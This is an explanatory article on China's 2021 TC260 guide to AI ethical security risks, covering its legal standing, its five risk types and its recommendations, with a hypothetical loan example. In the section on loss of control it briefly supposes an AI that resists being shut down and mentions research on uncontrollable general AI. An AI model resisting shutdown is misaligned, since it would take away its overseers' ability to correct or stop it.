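# China's 2021 TC260 guide on preventing the ethical and security risks of AI

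## Who issued the guide, and why

On 5 January 2021 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued a short guide on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Its title translates roughly as *Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards: Guidelines for Preventing the Ethical Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (网络安全标准实践指南—人工智能伦理安全风险防范指引). According to an English summary by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, the guide is for organisations and individuals who research and develop, design and manufacture, or deploy and apply AI, or who do related work.

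After some terms and definitions, the guide has two parts. The first describes the "ethical security risks" of AI, TC260's term for harm that AI may do to social values, individual rights, fairness or the assignment of responsibility. The second covers conduct, starting with basic requirements and then preventive measures for research and development, design and manufacture, deployment and application, and use. According to SESEC's summary, TC260 said it issued the guide because AI had changed people's lives quickly and brought these risks with it. The guide is advice, and ignoring it is not in itself an offence.

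### The committee

TC260 belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the government's standards-setting body. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, dates the committee's founding to 15 April 2002 in its database entry *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, also strongly influences its work. Wang Xiujun, a vice minister of the regulator, presided over the first meeting of TC260's second committee, according to *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, a notice from the American technology trade body USITO. Lu Wei, then head of the regulator, told the meeting that his agency and the national quality-inspection agency would use standards together to strengthen cybersecurity. Companies therefore have some reason to read even TC260's informal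 advice as a hint of what the regulator wants.

UNIDIR's entry gives the name TC260 used when it issued the guide. The committee still used that name in October 2023, on a draft of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). By 9 September 2024, when it released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), it had been renamed the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity.

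### Why a cybersecurity committee wrote about ethics

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*), which means both "security" and "safety", partly explains why TC260 issued a guide on AI ethics. The word occurs twice in the guide's title. In 网络安全 ("cybersecurity"), it refers to the protection of networks and data. In 伦理安全风险 ("ethical security risks" in the English title), it has a much wider meaning. None of the harms in SESEC's summary requires an attacker. For example, a lending model that rejects applicants from one province because past lenders did is unfair even if nobody has broken into it. An English reader would call that a matter of safety or fairness and would not expect to find it in a cybersecurity document. Because the Chinese word covers both security and safety, the subject fits TC260's work more naturally than the translation suggests.

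Translators have had trouble choosing between "security" and "safety". *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a later Chinese standard, has "security" in its official English title, but the translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses "safety" in most places, with a note explaining the difference. CSET's summary of TC260's 2019 white paper on AI standards uses both words, describing the subject as "AI security and safety standards". The English titles of TC260's recent documents tend to use "safety", as in the 2024 framework and the ethics guidelines of May 2026.

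The ambiguity affects how foreigners read Chinese policy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has argued that the loosely defined term for "AI safety" in policy documents has begun to include international concerns, especially about existential risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that view but urges caution about the belief that China and Western laboratories fear the same things. That caution applies even more to a text from January 2021. SESEC lists harms to values, rights, fairness and responsibility, and the word 安全 alone does not justify interpreting them as catastrophic risks.

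### What standing the guide has

Chinese government bodies publish national, industry and local standards, while associations and companies publish their own. Under the Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, standards are voluntary in principle, and the authorities may make them mandatory only in specified circumstances. Mandatory national standards have the prefix GB, and voluntary ones have GB/T.

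A mandatory standard can keep a product off the market. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于调整网络安全专用产品安全管理有关事项的公告* (2023), a joint announcement by five agencies, barred suppliers from selling listed specialised cybersecurity products from 1 July 2023 unless a qualified body had certified or tested them against the mandatory requirements of national standards. AI governance had no mandatory standards of this kind when TC260 issued its guide.

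The law firm Freshfields ranked the guide one step lower, calling it a "non-mandatory national standard" in *China “standardises” AI ethics*, written the same month. TC260, however, defines the whole practice guide series as "standards-related technical documents" (标准相关技术文件) that its secretariat organises and issues. This definition appears in the foreword to a 2026 draft practice guide on the safe application of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*. The series is meant to publicise cybersecurity standards and knowledge and to offer practical guidance on laws, policies, standards and topical incidents. Practice guides carry neither a GB nor a GB/T number, and the 2021 guide has the code TC260-PG-20211A.

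That definition came five years after the guide, and TC260 did not adopt rules for drafting and managing the series until 21 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines*. The committee may have used the category less precisely in 2021. But the guide's title includes the series name, and TC260 files it under the series code. Freshfields was right that the guide is not binding but most likely wrong about its rank.

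The 2026 draft has documents of all three sorts in its notes, and the verbs follow the rank.

| Code | Kind of document | Example in the 2026 draft | What the drafters ask of the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB | Mandatory national standard | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | "Meet" it (满足) |
| GB/T | Voluntary national standard | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services | "Refer to" it (参考) |
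| TC260-PG | Practice guide | TC260-PG-20211A, the 2021 guide | "Refer to" it (参考) |

A voluntary text can still matter in law. Two companies may write it into a contract, which obliges the supplier to comply with it. An industry association may adopt it for its members. Legislators and regulators may also refer to it in a binding rule, which gives it legal effect. Such a rule can refer even to documents that rank below national standards. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络安全标识管理办法* (2026) governs cybersecurity labels on internet-connected products. Producers join the scheme by choice, but regulators are to specify the "national standards or technical documents" that apply to each type of product. TC260 also treats these as separate categories, and the regulators can use either.

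The content of a voluntary text sometimes passes into a statute. According to Freshfields, TC260's Personal Information Security Specification, first introduced in 2017, formed the basis of the draft Personal Information Protection Law of October 2020. The firm thought it "would not be overly surprising" if the ethics guide turned out to be a similar first step. The specification is an imperfect precedent because it is a voluntary national standard, GB/T 35273, and so began a rank above the guide. It does show that drafters of Chinese law have been willing to borrow from TC260.

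### From the 2017 plan to the 2021 guide

The call for ethical norms came from the State Council, China's cabinet. In July 2017 it issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which is best known for aiming to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030 but also set a timetable for governance. By 2020 China was to have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations for some fields of AI. By 2025 it was to have the beginnings of a system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies, and be able to assess and control AI's security risks. A more complete system was due by 2030.

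To carry out the plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology led the creation of a coordinating office of fifteen departments in November 2017. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session on AI that the technology had to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and called for more research on its legal, ethical and social problems. In March 2019 the coordinating office set up an expert committee on AI governance, and the ministry invited scholars of public administration, computer science, ethics and other fields to join.

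The experts made a set of principles their main task for the year. They gathered suggestions online, held repeated discussions and consulted various parties, and on 17 June 2019 they published the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则*, the 2019 Governance Principles. There are eight:

- harmony and friendliness, with human welfare as the goal of AI development;
- fairness and justice, including the removal of bias and discrimination;
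- inclusiveness and sharing, including a narrower digital divide;
- respect for privacy in the collection, storage, processing and use of personal information;
- security and controllability, which takes in transparency, explainability and reliability;
- shared responsibility among developers, users and those whom AI affects;
- open collaboration across disciplines, regions and borders;
- agile governance, so that the authorities and developers find and deal with risks in time.

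The principles already contain much of the vocabulary TC260 later used. In the first, the experts asked developers to avoid misusing AI and ruled out abusing it. The list also covers privacy, discrimination, control and responsibility. But the principles are very general and offer little practical guidance to an engineer choosing a dataset or a hospital buying a diagnostic system. TC260 tried to fill that gap by dividing the guide's measures by role.

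In August 2020 five bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry, published a plan for AI standards, the Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2020). It divided the standards into eight branches, from terminology and chips to industry applications. The last branch, "security and ethics", was to run through all the others and "establish a compliance system for AI". The plan called for preparatory research on more than twenty key standards, on subjects including ethics, to be finished by 2021 and a first version of the whole system to be in place by 2023. Huanqiu's *五部门印发《国家新一代人工智能标准体系建设指南》* (2020) reproduces the covering notice, in which the five bodies asked provincial authorities and the relevant national technical committees, which would include TC260,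 to carry out the plan conscientiously.

In this branch, the planners split security and privacy into six groups of standards, covering everything from algorithms to smart door locks, but wrote only a few lines on ethics. Those lines covered the effects of AI services on traditional morality and the legal order, with healthcare, transport and emergency rescue as the main areas for research. TC260's guide, by contrast, applies to every form and use of AI and contains no rules for particular sectors, as Freshfields noted. It also treats ethical harm as a type of 安全 risk, whereas the planners had put ethics and security under separate headings. That brought ethics within TC260's remit, though neither SESEC nor Freshfields reports this as the committee's motive.

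TC260 released a draft in November 2020 that already included the final guide's five risks. The draft met the State Council's 2020 deadline for first ethical norms, but the final text, which followed about two months after the draft, missed it by five days. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that TC260 had the deadline in mind. A practice guide also suited a tight schedule, because TC260's secretariat could issue one itself.

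SESEC wrote that earlier Chinese standards work on AI had dealt mainly with technology and its uses in industry and society, and that the guide showed China now attached great importance to ethical risks too. For comparison, it cited the European Commission's expert group, which had published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019. The change SESEC described is a fair claim about standards but would be too strong for Chinese policy as a whole, which had included ethics in its timetable since 2017.

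### Sources and drafters

The law firm Freshfields reports that the guide cites the OECD's AI principles and builds on TC260's 2019 white paper. The firm also found the guide's list of concerns similar to those in earlier frameworks from Singapore, Hong Kong and the European Union, and judged that none of the general principles "charts new ground".

Xu (2021) gave another account in *Artificial intelligence developers, suppliers in China receive guidelines on ethical risks*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. It traced the guide to a 2019 Chinese document that advocates fairness, security and the protection of privacy in the country's AI industry. This description seems to fit the 2019 Governance Principles, which include all three by name, better than a white paper on security standards. The two accounts are compatible, since TC260 could have taken the guide's values from the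 experts' principles and its approach to risk from the committee's own earlier work.

It is harder to establish who drafted the guide. TC260 names the drafters of at least some of its practice guides. The foreword to the 2026 draft lists 22 organisations, including state research institutes, two large banks, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group, followed by several dozen individuals. SESEC and Freshfields name no drafters for the 2021 guide, so it is unclear from their accounts whether the companies it addresses also helped to write it.

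## The five risks the guide names

TC260 sorts the ethical security risks of AI into five types. The draft of November 2020 defined them, in English paraphrase, as follows:

- loss-of-control risk (失控性风险): an AI's behaviour or effects go beyond the range that its developers, designers and deployers have planned, understand and can control;
- social risk (社会性风险): abuse or misuse of AI damages social values or causes wider harm to society;
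- infringement risk (侵权性风险): AI harms people's basic rights, including those to their person, privacy and property;
- discrimination risk (歧视性风险): subjective or objective bias in AI harms particular groups of people;
- responsibility risk (责任性风险): the responsibilities of the parties involved are unclear.

TC260 kept the five types in the final guide but changed the title, which had mentioned only ethics, to refer to "ethical security risks".

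The final guide's opening, which Freshfields quotes, lists harms that correspond to four of the five types. It omits loss of control, perhaps because the drafters saw it as one way the other harms come about.

### Loss of control

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients nurses see first. The developer retrains it every week on new records, and after some months it starts to put elderly patients last. Nobody planned this, neither the hospital nor the developer can explain it, and the long waits harm those patients. This would count as loss of control even though nobody attacked the system and it never stopped working.

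The definition of loss of control covers effects as well as behaviour. A video app that recommends exactly what its engineers intended could still qualify if it affected public debate in a way they did not foresee and could not reverse. But only control by developers, designers and deployers counts, so a self-driving car that its passenger cannot stop is not out of control in this sense if its manufacturer can stop it.

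The definition is less clear about how much has to go wrong. It describes a range of behaviour that the makers and deployers planned, understand and can control. Read literally, behaviour that fails any one of these conditions is outside the range. A great deal of modern AI would then fall outside it, because developers often cannot explain how a neural network reaches its results, even when they can switch it off.

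TC260 had described this problem in its 2019 white paper on AI security standards. A TC260 working group wrote the paper with 29 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and IBM's Chinese subsidiary. In CSET's translation, the white paper attributes the "black box" character of neural networks partly to two properties. "Emergence" (涌现性) means that simple underlying rules produce complex collective behaviour, which nobody can trace to any single step. "Autonomy" means that the algorithms organise themselves, since they can "learn and evolve" from unlabelled data without a programmer intervening.

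The second property describes ordinary machine learning. The white paper discusses the autonomy of "today's weak AI", meaning systems built for particular tasks. The passage appears under the heading of explainability and transparency, and deals with the practical question of whether people can trust an algorithm in finance, healthcare or transport. Some English-language readers have taken the property as a warning about algorithmic "self-improvement", a term that usually suggests an AI redesigning itself to become more capable, but the translation does not support so strong a reading.

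Other passages in the white paper come closer to the guide's definition. According to one, AI systems often work in settings with too many possible states to test in detail, so they may meet situations their designers never considered. According to another, the behaviour of a system that keeps learning after deployment may be hard to predict. The hospital example above is a case of this kind. But the white paper had no separate category for such failures. It treated "controllability" mainly as the ability to prevent intentional or unintentional abuse, and it listed "uncontrollable security risks" as one of two meanings of AI abuse. The guide puts loss of control and misuse in separate categories. This is an improvement because the two problems need different remedies. Restricting who may use a system does little good if the system behaves in ways its makers did not expect.

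Nearly five years later, Li Qiang, a Chinese scholar of military law, wrote that Chinese literature had no definition of "loss of control" in the context of AI. Li's entry on the term appears in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The 2021 guide is a counterexample, unless one distinguishes "loss of control" from "loss-of-control risk". The entry quotes a later TC260 framework but not the guide. One omission is weak evidence of how widely people read the guide, but it suggests that the guide's definition had not become a standard reference.

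Li proposed that an AI system is out of control if it does not operate according to the goals humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. These two conditions roughly match "planned" and "can control" in the guide. Li's definition has no equivalent of "understand", which makes it easier to apply. A system that nobody can explain, but that does its job and responds to its operators, would be under control by Li's definition and might not be by TC260's.

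The guide's definition also does not specify how much control is enough. Li borrowed two tests from international law, where they help to decide whether a state is responsible for the acts of others. "Overall control" of an armed group means organising, coordinating or planning its operations as well as funding or equipping it. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular acts. By analogy, a company that sets an AI agent's goals and budget but does not approve each step has overall control but not effective control. The phrase "can control" in the guide's definition could refer to either kind.

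The guide's definition covers both ordinary malfunctions and highly autonomous systems, since it sets no minimum level of capability or autonomy. It fits some malfunctions badly, though. If a known fault makes a program crash and an engineer restarts it, the makers understand the event and can control it. An AI that resisted being shut down would clearly qualify, but the definition neither mentions nor requires such a system.

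Chinese researchers were already discussing that extreme when TC260 issued the guide. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, traced the dangers of a future general AI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that humans cannot control. The first two already occur in existing systems and could fall under the guide's definition today, while only the third requires a new kind of machine. The white paper concentrates on the AI of its time, so the drafters were most likely thinking mainly of existing learning systems and chose wording broad enough to cover later ones.

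### The other four risks

Social risk begins with people who use AI badly. Suppose someone clones an official's voice to spread a false flood warning. The warning would first harm the people who flee, and then everyone who stops believing real warnings. The white paper reported a similar technique in 2017, when criminals in Zhejiang, Hubei and elsewhere used synthetic speech to impersonate their victims' relatives. A single fraud like this mainly harms its victim, and the social harm comes when the practice spreads and people stop trusting phone calls.

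The white paper cited a draft international standard in which "misuse" meant relying on AI too much and "abuse" meant building a system without enough respect for its users' interests. Neither term need imply a criminal. In this sense, a doctor who stops checking an AI's diagnoses is misusing it.

Some social harms involve no misuse. The white paper raised concerns that machines would replace low- and medium-skilled workers and increase inequality, and that attentive companion robots might reduce people's need for one another. A factory that replaces its packers with robots is using the robots as intended. Because the guide ties social risk to abuse and misuse, this kind of harm does not fit easily under that heading, although a reader would look for it there first.

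Infringement risk concerns the rights of individuals. As a hypothetical example, a shopping app might infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant and sell that information to an insurer. This would infringe her privacy even if the inference was correct. The white paper describes a real case from February 2019, when the facial-recognition company SenseNets exposed the data of more than 2.5 million people, mainly because it had not protected a database with a password. An ordinary security lapse can therefore lead to what the guide considers an ethical harm.

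Discrimination risk concerns bias against groups of people. Suppose a clinic's automated booking line was trained on recordings of standard Mandarin and keeps hanging up on callers with strong regional accents. The guide's reference to "subjective or objective" bias seems to cover this kind of unintended exclusion. The white paper had similarly distinguished a designer's own prejudice from an accidentally skewed training set. It also said that deep learning may strengthen a bias already present in an algorithm, and it named crime assessment, lending and employment as areas where the resulting discrimination could do serious harm.

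Responsibility risk arises from the arrangements between the parties involved with an AI system. If a delivery robot injures a cyclist, for example, the manufacturer may blame the map supplier, the supplier may blame the delivery company, and the company may say that it followed the manual, leaving the cyclist with nobody to claim compensation from. The white paper raised the questions of who should answer for a medical misdiagnosis or a self-driving accident, and whether AI should have some legal rights. The guide's definition keeps only the more practical question of the parties' duties.

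### How the categories overlap

One event can belong to several of the five types of risk because they are different kinds of things. Loss of control and misuse are causes of harm, while infringement and discrimination are harms. Unclear responsibility is a failure of the institutions around the system, and it often causes harm after something else has gone wrong.

In a hypothetical case, a software company trains a hiring system on ten years of an employer's decisions and sells it as a way to sort applications for human reviewers. The employer, short of staff, lets it reject applicants automatically. The system marks down women, partly because it has learned to treat a gap in employment as a sign of maternity leave. When a rejected applicant complains, each company refers her to the other.

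| Type of risk | What the type describes | What it picks out in the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A cause | The system uses a rule that neither company planned or knew about |
| Social | A cause, with its effect on society | The employer uses a sorting tool to make final decisions, and the practice spreads |
| Infringement | A harm to individuals | The system infers private facts about applicants from their work histories |
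| Discrimination | A harm to a group | Women get fewer interviews than equally qualified men |
| Responsibility | A failure of arrangements | Neither company accepts the duty to investigate or compensate |

The overlap would matter most when counting incidents. One company might record this case as discrimination and another as loss of control, so a regulator who added up their reports would learn little about which problem was more common. If both recorded it under every heading that applied, one event would be counted as five. The labels also don't always show what needs fixing. "Discrimination" identifies the people who were hurt but not whether the fault was in the data, the model or the employer's use of it. A supplier that didn't want to discuss its training data could describe the case as the customer's misuse, which would be partly true.

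A list can avoid some of this by sorting risks on a single principle. *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, for example, sorts them by cause into malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and rogue AIs. That suits a work about preventing catastrophes, but discrimination would have no heading of its own, and reviewers using such a list could assess a biased hiring system without asking about bias.

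The mixed list is probably the better choice for TC260's intended readers, because it works well as a set of questions to ask before releasing a product. Engineers who looked only for malfunctions would find none in the hiring system, which accurately predicts the employer's past decisions. The discrimination heading prompts them to compare results for men and women, and the responsibility heading prompts somebody to decide who will handle complaints before any arrive. Overlap does little harm in a checklist, since a problem missed under one heading may be found under another.

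The definitions include no scale of severity or likelihood. A shop's chatbot that invents a discount and a control system that unexpectedly shuts down part of a power grid could both be cases of loss of control, and the definition doesn't rank the second as more serious. TC260's 2019 white paper had the beginnings of a scale. It made "classification" one of its three principles of AI security and proposed different standards according to the maturity of a technology and the security needs of its field.

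Other Chinese bodies have since ranked risks. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but gave it medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. That ranking gives regulators and companies a definite judgement to dispute, for example on the grounds that a very unlikely event can deserve attention if it would be disastrous enough. The guide's five definitions don't rank the risks, so a developer who can fix only one problem has to decide which without help.

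## What the guide asks of developers, manufacturers, deployers and users

Freshfields picked out seven recommendations from the conduct part of the guide as specific enough to act on. The firm doesn't say which of the part's headings, from basic requirements to use, each one comes under, though most clearly belong to a particular stage of a product's life. Its paraphrase also doesn't preserve the drafters' verbs, so a ban, a duty and a call for caution would all look alike. The firm words only one item, the use of AI as the sole basis for certain decisions, as something to avoid. A company deciding what to do first would want to know which clauses TC260 considered strictest, even though the guide is non-binding.

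| What TC260 recommends, according to Freshfields | Where it fits best | Main risks it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reducing ethical and security risks throughout the product's life | Basic requirements | All five, especially loss of control |
| Record key development decisions and set up ways to trace ethical risks | Research and development | Responsibility, discrimination |
| Set up fail-safes and human intervention, and review incidents | Design and manufacture, deployment | Loss of control |
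| Explain functions, limits, security risks and possible effects | Design and manufacture, deployment | Social risk, through misuse |
| Do not rely on AI as the sole basis for decisions in five fields | Deployment | Infringement, discrimination |
| Offer alternatives without AI | Deployment | Infringement, discrimination |
| Give users accessible channels for feedback and complaints | Deployment, use | Responsibility |

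To see how these duties work together, suppose a software company trains a model to predict whether small businesses will repay their loans. A second company builds the model into a product with data feeds, screens and controls, and a city bank buys it. Ms Zhao, who sells fruit from a market stall, applies for a loan and the bank refuses her.

### Basic requirements

TC260 wrote the guide in line with Chinese laws, regulations and social values, according to SESEC. The most practical general recommendation for companies is probably "agile governance", which Freshfields describes as continually reducing ethical and security risk across the product's life. Under this approach, a company should keep checking a system after its release and correct problems as they appear.

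In the loan example, a local factory might close a year after the bank installs the system, and hundreds of its former employees might open stalls and apply for loans. The model's training data included few people like them, so its predictions about them may be wrong. A monthly comparison of refusals and defaults among different kinds of applicant might reveal this problem, which a check before the launch could not have found.

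It is less clear who should make the comparison. The developer doesn't know the bank's new customers, and the bank may never have seen the training data. Each company could review its own part carefully and still miss a fault that appears only when the parts work together. The three companies would need to agree on which of them will review the whole system. The bank is the most sensible choice because it has the results.

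### Research and development

The developer first has to choose its data. The bank can supply repayment histories for five years of loans, but only for applicants its loan officers approved. Nobody knows whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. If the officers distrusted market traders, the data will include few of them, and the model will have little evidence that people like Ms Zhao repay their debts.

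The developer must also choose an algorithm. A loan officer can read a simple scorecard that adds and subtracts points for a dozen facts about the applicant. A neural network may predict repayment better but give no reasons that anyone at the bank could follow.

TC260 recommends that developers document such decisions, and Freshfields gives the selection of datasets and algorithms as examples. The recommendation also covers ways of tracing ethical risks. Here, a developer could usefully record that the data contained few traders, what it did about this, and who approved the result. Tracing takes more work because somebody must keep the model version and the facts it used for every application, so that an investigator can trace a refusal to its cause.

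The record mainly addresses responsibility risk, because it makes it harder for each company to blame the others. It helps less against discrimination, because a developer can describe a bad dataset accurately and still use it.

The word "key" also leaves much to the developer's judgement. A developer might count any payment more than 30 days late as a default. That rule could hurt fruit sellers, whose income is seasonal, as much as the choice of dataset does, but an engineer might regard it as a technical detail. There is another gap after the sale. If the second company retrains the model every quarter on the bank's new loans, it is choosing data too, but it may not think of this as research and development.

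### Design and manufacture

If the firm that supplies income data to the bank starts reporting figures in thousands of yuan, an applicant who earns 8,000 yuan a month will appear to earn 8, and the system will refuse almost everyone. For such cases, TC260 recommends fail-safe mechanisms, including a way for people to intervene, and a review after the incident.

These mechanisms are needed however thorough the testing. The designers of the loan product may not foresee a change of units, but they can make the system stop when refusals suddenly double.

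They must then decide what should happen to the applications. A machine tool can usually stop safely, but a lending system has no equally harmless state. Refusing everybody protects the bank but hurts the applicants, and approving everybody leaves some of them with debts they cannot pay. The best fail-safe is probably to send the applications to loan officers. The manufacturer can build the switch, but the bank has to keep paying enough loan officers to handle the work.

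A review should also lead the bank to correct the data feed, find everyone it refused that morning and assess them again. If the bank only corrected the feed, it would regain control of the system, but the people it wrongly refused would still have no loans.

The manufacturer is also well placed to explain the product. According to Freshfields, TC260 wants users to receive an accurate, complete and unambiguous account of an AI's functions, limitations, security risks and possible impact. For the loan system, such an account might include the following:

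- it estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year;
- it is less reliable for people with irregular incomes;
- it stores financial records that a thief could misuse;
- it may lead the bank to refuse a loan.

Such an account helps prevent misuse, including excessive trust in a system. A loan officer who knows about the second point has a reason to examine Ms Zhao's application more closely. But the bank can tell its customers only what its suppliers have told it, and a supplier competing for a contract has little incentive to disclose a weakness.

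Ms Zhao will also want to know why the bank refused her in particular, which a general description of the system does not explain. With the scorecard, an employee could show her which facts lowered her score, but with the neural network this may be impossible. In *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）*, a later white paper from a TC260 working group, 姚, 上官 and colleagues (2023) wrote that poor explainability had long been a main obstacle to using AI in court judgments and lending, and that the problem had become harder as models grew. They added that methods such as simplifying the models had had limited effect. The developer's choice of algorithm, perhaps years earlier, can therefore determine what the bank is able to tell her.

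### Deployment and application

The most demanding item in Freshfields' list is that organisations should not rely on AI as the sole basis for decisions in public services, financial services, health, welfare or education. A wrong decision in these fields can leave someone without an income, medical treatment or a school place. Lending is a financial service, so the bank should not decide on a loan from the system's score alone.

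Much depends on what counts as another basis. Suppose one loan officer confirms 400 of the system's recommendations in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each, including opening the file. Although she formally makes every decision, in practice the score determines nearly all of them. To add anything, she needs time, permission to overrule the system, and information that the system lacks, such as Ms Zhao's handwritten sales ledger. The bank could easily test this by counting how often its officers disagree with the score. If they never do, they are probably not adding a second basis.

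One objection to the rule is that a human reviewer could make the system's results less fair. Loan officers have prejudices too, and in this example theirs produced the gap in the data. The rule makes most sense if people and software tend to make different mistakes, which is less likely when the software has learned from the same people.

TC260 also recommends offering alternatives without AI, and Freshfields notes that this extends beyond the five fields. It covers people for whom an AI option is unsuitable, for instance because of a physical disability, and people who prefer not to use one. Suppose a bank requires applicants to complete a face scan by looking at a moving dot. Under this recommendation, it should offer another way to apply to a blind applicant who may be unable to complete the scan, and also to an applicant who could complete it but doesn't want to.

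This goes further than a rule about accuracy, since a customer can refuse even an AI that works perfectly. It addresses the risk of infringement by making personal data easier to withhold, and the risk of discrimination by keeping a service open to people the technology excludes. This was a practical concern in China. One example of misuse that 姚 and colleagues gave was property managers forcing people to use facial recognition at the gates of housing estates.

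However, an alternative can exist in name only. If the app answers in three minutes and the branch takes three weeks, a trader who needs stock for a holiday has little choice but to use the app. And if the branch employee types her details into the same system, her request still goes through the same AI.

### Use

Accounts of the guide differ slightly on whether it addresses users directly. Xu listed users, developers and designers among those receiving guidance. SESEC did not list users among the addressees but gave "customer use" as the last of the headings on prevention. Each item in Freshfields' list that mentions users gives them an explanation, an alternative or a means of complaint, and none sets out what users should do.

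It is also unclear who counts as a user of the loan system. The loan officer operates it, while Ms Zhao may never see it. SESEC's word "customer" suggests that she is a user too. She would need to be one for TC260's recommendation of easily accessible channels for users' feedback and complaints to cover her.

Suppose a fruit seller calls the number in the bank's message refusing her a loan. An employee finds that her income is correct in the file and that the system marked her down for irregular deposits. A loan officer then looks at her ledger and approves the loan. Her complaint doesn't change the model, so it will also mark down the next fruit seller with irregular deposits.

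To prevent that, the bank must pass the complaint to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the developer, who can consult the record of the dataset and retrain the model. Each company has a reason not to act. The bank has satisfied its customer, the manufacturer did not train the model, and the developer has no contract with the bank. TC260 recommends a complaint channel, a review and a record, but Freshfields describes no duty to connect them. The companies can create one by contract. For example, the bank could require its suppliers to investigate any pattern of complaints within 30 days and to pay for the correction if they are at fault.

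Complaints will also not reveal every problem, because many refused applicants will never call, especially if they do not know that an AI assessed them. The bank still needs to check its results even if nobody complains.

### Guidance in Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom

Freshfields found TC260's advice on human oversight less structured than that in two earlier texts, the Model AI Governance Framework from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission and the Ethical Accountability Framework from Hong Kong's privacy commissioner. All three broadly aim for proper human oversight.

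The more structured Singapore framework has companies consider how likely and how severe a harm would be, and then choose how closely people should be involved. A person may make the final decision, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or take no part. The bank could use this method to justify a full human review of a large business loan and a lighter one of a small overdraft. TC260's rule, as Freshfields summarises it, gives the bank less help with that choice, but it is harder to evade because a bank cannot avoid it by deciding that its loans carry little risk.

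On explanation, the firm thought TC260 had offered nothing close to the detailed recommendations and illustrations in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, or to the Singapore framework. The British guidance distinguishes six kinds of explanation, including the reasons for a decision, the data behind it and who is responsible for it. Ms Zhao would want all three. The British guidance also had a different purpose, which was to help organisations comply with data protection law that already bound them. China's Personal Information Protection Law was still a draft when TC260 issued its guide.

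TC260's recommendation against using AI as the sole basis for decisions also had a precedent. European Union law already restricted fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, except in cases such as explicit consent.

A short text for every sector is still useful. All three companies in the loan example could read it and write its recommendations into their contracts, and so could a hospital or school with no specialist lawyers. It also applies to new products before anyone has written rules for them. The European Commission's white paper of February 2020 instead proposed legal requirements for high-risk sectors. That approach lets regulators be precise where mistakes would do the most harm, but they must first decide which sectors to include. TC260 did a little of both by naming five fields in an otherwise general document.

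### Thresholds, tests, audits and penalties

Freshfields' account of the guide includes no numerical thresholds, and the loan example shows why a bank would want them. If the bank refuses 30% of salaried applicants and 45% of market traders, the difference could come from bias or from a real difference in repayment. A strict test would require equal approval rates. Another would require the bank to approve reliable traders as often as reliable employees, and a system can pass this test while failing the first. The second test is arguably fairer, but it depends on knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, and the bank does not know that.

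The guide lacks tests partly because the field lacked them, and TC260 could hardly have copied an agreed test from its other work. More than two years later, 姚 and colleagues still listed common definitions and measures of reliability, explainability and fairness among the standards that China needed. They described fairness as equal treatment of people of different sexes, races and cultural backgrounds. That description gives the bank no figure to aim for and does not mention occupation. They also found no shared view of how to judge whether an AI is explainable. China's first national standard on AI security, for assessing machine-learning algorithms, was only then about to be published, and one on automated decisions using personal information was at an early stage.

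The guide could more easily have included audits, since it already recommends keeping records that an outside auditor could examine. But Freshfields mentions no duty to commission an audit or to show the records to anyone, so the developer could document its data thoroughly and never share the documentation. Requiring the developer to share it with the bank on request would have added little work and closed part of the gap between the roles.

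The firm reports no penalties either, as expected for a non-binding text. The science ministry's expert committee took the same approach in the norms it issued eight months later. According to CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), those norms do not specify enforcement or mention punishments. Of the four omissions, this is probably the least serious for a first guide, because a regulator could not fairly fine the bank for refusing too many market traders until someone had set a limit and decided how to count them.

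## What later Chinese norms and standards took from it

If a later text cites the 2021 guide, that would settle the question of influence. Wording or categories peculiar to the guide are good evidence even without a citation. Similarity alone proves little, because TC260 and most later drafters worked from the same 2019 Governance Principles. A clause against discrimination, for example, could have come from the guide or from the Principles.

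The best evidence that a later document drew on the guide is material that appears in the guide but not in the 2019 principles. The names of the five risks are the most distinctive example. Each ends in 性风险, a slightly awkward construction (失控性风险 is literally "loss-of-control-type risk"), and two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have come up with all five independently. The list of five fields in which organisations should not rely on AI alone for decisions is also distinctive. Dates matter too, because a document written before the guide could not have borrowed from it.

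### The Ethical Norms of September 2021

On 25 September 2021 the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee published the Ethical Norms, which are also advisory. They contain six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for management, research and development, supply, and use. The committee wrote in the preamble that it was carrying out the State Council's 2017 plan and adding detail to the 2019 Governance Principles. It did not mention TC260's guide there.

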